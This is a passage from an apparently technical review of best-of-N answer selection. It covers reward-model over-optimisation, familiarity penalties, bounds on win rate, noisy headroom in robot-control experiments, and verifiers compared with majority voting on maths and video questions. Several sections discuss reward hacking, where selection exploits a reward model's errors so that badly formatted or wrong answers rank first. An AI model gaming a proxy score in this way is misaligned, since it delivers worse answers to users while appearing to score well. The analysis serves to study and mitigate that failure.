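T(y) is the reward model's internal representation of answer y, taken from its first ten layers. P(y) is a second network's prediction of that representation. The second network trains only on ordinary answers from the generator, without correctness labels, so it should predict badly for answers unlike those. Its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

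The researchers generated up to 512 answers per problem with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained the predictor on answers to GSM8K's training questions. They tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy across all values of N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
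| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K, though accuracy still fell 1.5 points from its peak. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% improvement over the reward model's final accuracy. That figure is relative, and it matches a comparison of the new method's best result with the reward model's result at N = 512. With 512 candidates for both, the difference is 9.6 percentage points. The gain over ordinary best-of-N at its best pool size is 3.3 points, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding the accuracy lost when the pool is too large.

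On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. This mainly shows how bad this reward model's top choices were on tasks far from its training data. On BigBench-Hard, its pick from 512 answers was right less than 2% of the time. The result is only weak evidence for combining the reward score with the familiarity score.

Some of the improvement also comes from familiarity helping to filter out badly formatted answers. The prompt requires the final answer in a particular form, and Yu and colleagues note that on easier problems most responses contain the right result but not all of them follow the format. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong and badly formatted answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. A simple format check might provide part of the same improvement with very little computation.

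Accuracy at N = 512 was 81.0% when the predictor's target was the reward model's own representation, but never exceeded 74.9% when the target was a randomly initialized network. Simplified predictors gave higher accuracy despite having about twice the error, probably because the lowest-error predictors also predicted well for unusual answers, which then no longer stood out.

Yu and colleagues support the method with a theorem for a simplified setting in which answers are normally distributed vectors and both true quality and score are linear functions of them. Ordinary best-of-N then captures a fixed share of the headroom,

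$$\text{capture} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + v_{\text{error}}/v_{\text{quality}}}}$$

where v_quality is the variance of true quality and v_error is the variance of the score's error. This is the within-task correlation again, so their result is another derivation of the Gaussian formula. With a suitable penalty, capture instead tends to 1 as the pool grows. But in this setting ordinary best-of-N never gets worse with more candidates, so the theorem doesn't explain the decline that motivated the method.

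The experiments cover only one small generator and mostly one small, older reward model. The penalty could do more harm with a better reward model, because an unusual answer may also be unusually good. Averaging several reward models is another remedy. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues, which found that averaging reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. We would expect this if the reward models share some of their errors.

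### Is best-of-N still a good method?

In theory, another method can make better use of the same scores than best-of-N, according to a 2025 analysis by Huang and colleagues. They assumed that the reward model's squared error is small on typical answers and measured performance by expected true reward. In this setting, best-of-N is not optimal even with the best choice of N, and a more complicated method that penalizes unlikely answers does better. In their experiments, however, well-tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed that method.

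Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion by measuring success differently. (Block also co-wrote the 2025 analysis.) They use the win rate, the chance that the selected answer is better than a fresh answer from the same generator, with ties counted as half. A random pick has a win rate of 50%, and an oracle choosing from N candidates has a win rate of N/(N + 1) if no two answers are equally good. Apart from ties, their measure of the reward model's error, ε, is the share of random answer pairs that the model puts in the wrong order.

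Their main theorem compares best-of-N with any other source of answers, called the comparator. It could be, for example, a hypothetical model that always gives one of the generator's best 1% of answers. Apart from a constant factor, the shortfall in win rate is at most

$$N\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon) + \mathcal{E}_M, \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

The first term is the loss from reward hacking. Best-of-N can't make any answer more than N times as likely as under the generator, so selection can magnify the error rate by at most a factor of N. The second term, 𝓔_M, is the loss from having too few candidates. It measures how much of the comparator's probability exceeds M times the generator's. For the comparator in the example, 𝓔_M is 1 − M/100 until M reaches 100 and zero after that. Increasing N raises the first term and lowers the second, so an intermediate pool size is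 best.

The verifier that gave some candidates a score of 5 has an ε of about 1%, so Nε reaches 1 at N = 100, roughly where the verifier's capture collapsed.

Sriraman and Block also prove that no method that only samples from the generator and reads the reward model's scores can guarantee a shortfall smaller by more than a logarithmic factor. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is therefore essentially optimal for win rate in the worst case.

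The two analyses are compatible. The pessimistic result on expected reward relies on rare answers with very high true reward that the reward model fails to detect. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is worth 1,000 points and the rest are worth between 0 and 1. A method that misses the rare answer and picks one of the best ordinary answers loses almost all of the possible reward, but it still beats nearly every random answer, so its win rate barely falls.

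Win rate is a sensible choice if people only say which of two chatbot replies they prefer, because the size of the difference is then hard to define. If a few answers are extremely valuable or harmful, win rate hides how valuable or harmful they are, because it treats a disastrous answer the same as one that is slightly worse than everything else. Capture, like expected reward, depends on the actual values of quality.

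For right-or-wrong answers, the gain in win rate is exactly half the gain in accuracy, so capture is the same for both. Huang and colleagues found that well-tuned best-of-N is optimal in this case, so their pessimistic result does not apply to maths problems.

The theorem is also of little use for predicting the gain from a real verifier. A verifier with a within-task correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 puts 33% to 40% of pairs in the wrong order. With an ε that high, the first term of the bound exceeds 1 at N = 4, even before multiplying by the unknown constant factor. A shortfall in win rate can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't constrain it.

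### Choosing from the top group

Best-of-N is optimal for win rate only if N is well chosen, and it still deteriorates when N is too large. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block propose drawing N candidates and returning a random one from the top N/M by score. With M = 20 and 1,000 candidates, that means picking at random from the 50 highest-scoring answers. Selection then makes no answer more than about 20 times as likely as before, however large the pool. The bound on the shortfall becomes

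$$\mathcal{E}_M + M\varepsilon + \frac{1}{N}$$

apart from a constant factor, and it no longer gets worse as N grows.

With the verifier that gives 1% of candidates a score of 5, about ten of the top 50 candidates in a pool of 1,000 have the misleading feature, and the other 40 are good. We calculate that a random choice among the 50 has an expected quality of about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring candidate in the same pool is no better than average, and ordinary best-of-N gives only 1.53 at its best pool size, 23 candidates.

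This protection reduces the gain when the verifier is good. If every score equaled the true quality, a random pick from the top 5% would average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.2 for the best of 1,000. Developers also still have to choose a parameter, M instead of N. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the main method wherever developers don't need a guarantee against decline.

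## Robot control and video questions: errors in measured headroom

Capture divides a verifier's gain by the headroom, so it can mislead even if researchers measure the gain perfectly. In a 2026 study of robot control, for example, luck inflated the headroom. In another 2026 study, on questions about videos, some verifiers beat a random pick but lost to a majority vote.

### One run per candidate

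A world action model controls a robot and predicts what the robot's camera will see after each movement. It can generate several short movements from the same position, so a developer can score the predicted outcomes and have the robot make the movement with the highest score.

In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured the headroom for choosing among candidate movements in RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks. They saved 48 states from four tasks and had the model Cosmos Policy propose 16 candidate movements in each. For each candidate, they restored the state, carried out the movement, and let the model control the robot until it succeeded or ran out of time. A random candidate led to success 68.9% of the time. At least one candidate led to success in 79.2% of the states, so the headroom appeared to be 10.3 points.

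All of that headroom comes from six states. In the other 42, either every candidate succeeded or every candidate failed. The published percentages imply that only 17 of the 96 runs from those six states succeeded, but the oracle's score counts all six states as successes.

Headroom is hard to measure because a candidate's quality is its chance of success, while a single run gives only a success or a failure. The model's later decisions are partly random, so a good candidate can fail and a bad one can succeed. Suppose 16 candidates are identical, and each has an independent 10% chance of success. At least one will succeed 81% of the time, so the measured headroom is 71 points when the true headroom is zero.

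This is a case of the optimizer's curse, in which the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler with formalizing the idea in 2006 and traces the related "winner's curse" to auctions of oil leases.

### Testing the oracle's pick again

Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same model on three RoboCasa tasks. With one run per candidate, the headroom was similar, at 12.3 points over 84 states. They then ran the candidates four more times in every state where the first outcomes had differed. They did the same in a random quarter of the other states, which they weighted to represent all the states without a difference.

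They used these extra runs to compare two oracles. The single-run oracle takes the best outcome from one run of each candidate. The held-out oracle picks the candidate with the most successes in three runs and is scored on that candidate's fourth run. With 16 candidates, the single-run oracle gained 0.102 over a random pick (95% interval 0.036 to 0.190). The held-out oracle gained 0.009 (−0.001 to 0.023), or 9% as much. Adding candidates kept raising the single-run oracle's gain but left the held-out oracle's gain near zero.

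The candidate movements were almost the same. After 16 steps, the robot's hand position typically differed by only 1.5 to 3.5 millimetres between candidates. About 98% of the variation in outcomes between candidates changed when Gao and colleagues used different random numbers after the movement.

They also point out that shuffling the outcomes among the candidates in each round of runs would not change the single-run headroom. That headroom depends only on how many candidates succeeded in each round, so it contains no information about whether any candidate is consistently better.

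The held-out oracle has the opposite bias. Three runs are too few to choose reliably among 16 candidates, so it will miss some real differences, and its gain is a lower bound on the true headroom. To narrow the range, Gao and colleagues ran each candidate 17 times for three models on another robot benchmark, LIBERO-Plus. Choosing on 16 runs and scoring on the remaining one gives a tighter lower bound. The best average over all 17 runs gives an upper bound, because it still includes some luck.

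| Model | Single-run headroom | Share that held up with three runs | Lower bound from 17 runs | Upper bound from 17 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 7.3 points | 15% | 24% | 52% |
| Flex-π | 4.7 points | 18% | 33% | 66% |
| Fast-WAM | 7.3 points | 9% | 33% | 63% |
| Streaming-WAM | 3.1 points | −9% | not measured | not measured |

Luck made up roughly half to three quarters of the apparent headroom for Cosmos Policy, and one third to two thirds for Flex-π and Fast-WAM. Most of the headroom was probably luck, but the 17-run results don't prove it. Gao and colleagues' registered prediction that the upper bound for Cosmos Policy would be clearly below 50% failed. The negative share for Streaming-WAM is consistent with zero.

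Overestimating the headroom makes the share that a verifier captures look too low. In the RoboCasa test, the verifier was Cosmos Policy's value head, which estimates how well things will turn out. Its picks gained 0.006 over random ones, which is 6% of the single-run headroom but two thirds of the held-out gain.

I wouldn't trust either figure, because a ratio of two numbers this close to zero is mostly noise. In a related test, the value head's within-task rank correlation with success was between −0.05 and 0.05 for such candidates, although it separated promising states from hopeless ones with an AUC of 0.90. This is the same gap between pooled and within-task correlation as before, but with states in place of prompts.

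### Noisy labels in the Gaussian model

A single robot run gives an extremely noisy quality label. Human ratings and one-off scores from a language model are noisy too. As with the labels for chatbot replies, this noise lowers the measured correlation and capture by the same factor in the Gaussian model, and that factor depends on how noisy the labels are.

Suppose each label L is the true quality Q plus a normally distributed error that is independent of both quality and the verifier's score. Let λ be the share of the label's within-task variance that is real, so that λ = σ_Q²/σ_L². The error doesn't change the covariance between score and label, but it increases the label's standard deviation from σ_Q to σ_Q/√λ. The measured correlation is therefore

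$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,Q)}{\sigma_S\,\sigma_L} = \sqrt{\lambda}\,\rho$$

The verifier's average gain is still ρ·σ_Q·m_N, but the measured headroom rises to σ_L·m_N, so

$$\text{capture}_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho\,\sigma_Q\,m_N}{\sigma_L\,m_N} = \sqrt{\lambda}\,\rho$$

The formula therefore still appears to hold, and a successful test of it says nothing about whether the labels are any good.

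If half of the label variance is real, √λ is 0.71, and a measured correlation of 0.27 means a true correlation and a true capture of 0.38. Landesberg measured 0.27 in his main test, with labels that appear to be single GPT-5 scores. Nobody has published λ for those labels. If λ were 0.5, the judge's measured capture of 21% would correspond to a true capture of about 30%, and the headroom would be about 6.0 points instead of 8.5. The gain would stay at about 1.8 points, so the judge would be no more useful to a developer.

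Researchers can estimate λ by labeling every candidate twice. If the errors are independent, the within-task correlation between the two sets of labels is λ. Psychologists call dividing by √λ the correction for attenuation.

The correlation between two sets of labels has to be computed within tasks, because a pooled correlation makes the labels look more reliable for selection than they are. Suppose 81% of the label variance comes from differences between tasks, as in Landesberg's data, and label noise makes up 5% of the total. The pooled correlation would be 0.95. But only 19% of the variance is within tasks, and noise accounts for 5 of those 19 points, so the within-task correlation, λ, is 0.74.

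Averaging several labels per candidate also helps. With k labels, the real share of the variance becomes

$$\lambda_k = \frac{k\lambda}{1+(k-1)\lambda}$$

Four labels raise λ from 0.5 to 0.8. For the nearly identical robot movements in RoboCasa, λ for a single run was about 0.02, so reaching 0.5 would take about 47 runs per candidate.

With two labels per candidate, we can also estimate the true headroom. If the oracle picks by the first label and we score its pick by the second, the Gaussian model predicts that a share λ of the measured headroom remains. The true headroom is a larger share, √λ, because an oracle with only one noisy label often picks the wrong candidate. For Cosmos Policy on LIBERO-Plus, choosing on one run kept 10% of the measured headroom. The estimated true share is therefore √0.10, or about 32%, which is within the range of 24% to 52% from 17 runs.

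The agreement isn't always so good. Gao and colleagues also estimated how much outcomes vary between candidates and between runs. Those estimates imply a √λ of 29% for Cosmos Policy and 26% for the other two models. The 26% is below the estimated lower bound of 33%, but within that bound's margin of error. The correction is only a rough guide here because successes and failures are not normally distributed and a few states account for most of the headroom.

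In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best on a small set of questions. They measured how much of the winning rewrite's lead over the average rewrite remained on other questions. With 16 questions for choosing, only 1% to 51% of the lead remained, depending on the setting. A similar Gaussian model predicted this share well, with a mean absolute error of 0.064, but tended to overestimate it when a few rewrites were disastrously bad.

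The correction fails if the verifier and the labels share errors. Suppose long answers get higher scores from both, regardless of quality. Part of the measured gain then comes from length. This raises both the correlation and the capture, and dividing by √λ would inflate them further. Labeling twice with the same model wouldn't reveal the problem, because both labels would have the same bias.

### Candidates worse than the default

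The obvious way to increase real headroom in the robot experiments is to make the candidates differ more. Gao and colleagues did this by shifting the model's planned movement by about 2 to 10 centimetres along one of the robot's axes. With these candidates, 67% to 95% of the headroom measured from single runs remained in fresh runs.

But the shifted movements were worse on average than the planned one, which makes a random pick a poor baseline. In one test with Cosmos Policy, the pool contained the planned movement and six shifted ones. Compared with the planned movement, a random pick's success rate was 8.1 points lower and the held-out oracle's was 11.2 points higher. The headroom over a random pick was therefore about 19.3 points, and a verifier would have to capture 42% of it to match a robot that always executed the planned movement. The value head did worse than a random pick, with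 a success rate 9.6 points below that of the planned movement.

The same calculation works for any alternative to the verifier:

$$\text{break-even capture} = \frac{\text{alternative} - \text{random}}{\text{oracle} - \text{random}}$$

Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by training one predictor to estimate whether the planned movement would fail and another to rank the shifted ones. The robot considers a shifted movement only if the first predictor predicts a failure. This raised the success rate from 76.9% to 81.6% on new episodes of the training tasks, and from 62.6% to 69.8% on tasks that neither predictor was trained on.

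### Majority vote as the baseline

When answers are short enough to compare, as in maths or multiple choice, the usual alternative to a verifier is a majority vote over the same N answers.

Suppose a random answer is right 50% of the time, the majority vote 62% and the oracle 80%. A verifier with a capture of 0.3 gains 30% of the 30-point gap between a random answer and the oracle, or 9 points, and reaches 59%. That is three points below the majority vote, even though the verifier's scores can have a clearly positive correlation with correctness. To match the vote, the verifier needs a capture of 12/30, or 0.40, which in the Gaussian model means a within-task correlation of at least 0.40.

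The vote is a kind of verifier that scores each answer by how many candidates agree with it. It picks the right answer when that answer is more common than any single wrong one. On GSM8K, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* reports almost the same overall accuracy for its verifier (76.5%) and the vote (75.4%), but they did well on different problems. Where most of the 32 answers were right, the vote was right 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%. On the remaining problems, the vote was right 19.3% of the time, slightly less often than a random pick, while the overall figures imply that the verifier was right about 38% of the time.

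The vote can be a weak alternative on hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) found that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond's science questions for one small model and 65.7% for another. Average accuracy didn't necessarily fall, because a question that drops from a 10% chance of being right to zero loses only 10 percentage points, while one that rises from 60% to nearly 100% gains almost 40. A developer therefore needs to compare the averages.

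### Does more headroom mean more benefit?

*Selecting or Solving?* tests whether verifiers help more when the oracle has a bigger lead over the majority vote. In the main tests, Qwen3.5-27B generated eight answers to each multiple-choice question about a video. A second model, the verifier, then viewed frames from the video and picked an answer. The two strongest verifiers were Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

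The comparison covers three benchmarks. The "alone" column gives the verifier's accuracy when it answers the questions without seeing the candidates. We calculated these accuracies from the published differences.

| Benchmark | Headroom above the vote | Verifier | Vote | Verifier alone | Verifier's pick | Gain over the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempCompass | about 11 points | Muse Spark 1.1 | 79.2% | 88.3% | 87.2% | +7.9 |
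| TempCompass | about 11 points | GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.1% | 87.4% | 88.5% | +9.4 |
| MLVU-Test | about 14 points | Muse Spark 1.1 | 73.2% | 68.3% | 74.0% | +0.8 |
| MLVU-Test | about 14 points | GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.9% | 59.7% | 70.9% | −2.0 |
| VRBench | about 6 points | Muse Spark 1.1 | 91.0% | 84.1% | 87.8% | −3.3 |
| VRBench | about 6 points | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.9% | 85.3% | 89.3% | −1.6 |

MLVU-Test, the benchmark with the most headroom, gave no statistically significant gain, while both verifiers clearly beat the vote on TempCompass. These results are consistent with the rule that gain equals headroom times capture, because capture, the share of the headroom that the verifiers obtained, varied much more than the headroom did.

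Three benchmarks with headrooms between 6 and 14 points are too few to rule out a relationship, and the paper claims only that it found no evidence for one. It suggests instead that no verifier beats a vote that is already right more than about 87% of the time. That threshold is based on two sets of candidates. In one of them, Muse both generated and checked the answers, which could also explain why its checking did not help.

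Part of the TempCompass gain doesn't come from selection, because the standard scoring also credits right answers from outside the pool. When only answers from the pool get credit, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy falls from 88.5% to 84.3%, and its gain over the vote falls from 9.4 points to about 5. This stricter scoring may slightly understate the gain from selection, since a verifier required to choose from the pool might have picked a right answer.

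A verifier's accuracy when it answers the questions without seeing any candidates seems to predict its gain over the vote better than headroom does. In the table, both verifiers clearly beat the vote only on TempCompass, where each one's own answers were at least eight points more accurate than the vote. On the other two benchmarks, their own answers were less accurate than the vote, and neither verifier produced a significant gain. We noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other benchmarks.

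Results on Video-Holmes, where every verifier chose from the same candidates, show the same pattern. The paper's "Selection Increment" is the verifier's accuracy when picking from the candidates minus its accuracy when answering on its own. We calculated capture from the random baseline's accuracy of 55.6% and the oracle's 78.8%.

| Verifier | Accuracy alone | Selection Increment | Accuracy of its picks | Capture |
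|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | +19.3 | 51.8% | −0.16 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | +17.6 | 57.3% | 0.07 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | +10.9 | 58.6% | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | +7.9 | 62.0% | 0.28 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.4% | +2.5 | 61.9% | 0.27 |

The paper emphasizes that weaker solvers have larger increments and describes Phi-3.5-Vision as selecting far better than it solves. This is true but misleading, because Phi-3.5-Vision's picks are worse than random. A model that is right 32.5% of the time alone would have an increment of 23.1 points if it picked candidates at random, more than Phi-3.5-Vision achieved. Phi-3.5-Vision may do worse than random partly because it favors options near the start of the list. The paper warns against using the increment to rank verifiers.

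The majority vote is right 58.9% of the time on Video-Holmes, so the break-even capture is 0.14. InternVL3-38B falls just short of it, and only the two strongest models exceed it. Their advantage is no longer statistically significant when only answers from the pool count and the paper corrects for testing several verifiers.

A strong verifier may also be more accurate when it answers a question directly than when it picks from candidates. On TempCompass, Muse was right 88.3% of the time on its own and 87.2% when it picked from the eight candidates, so a developer with access to Muse would have done better to ask it directly.
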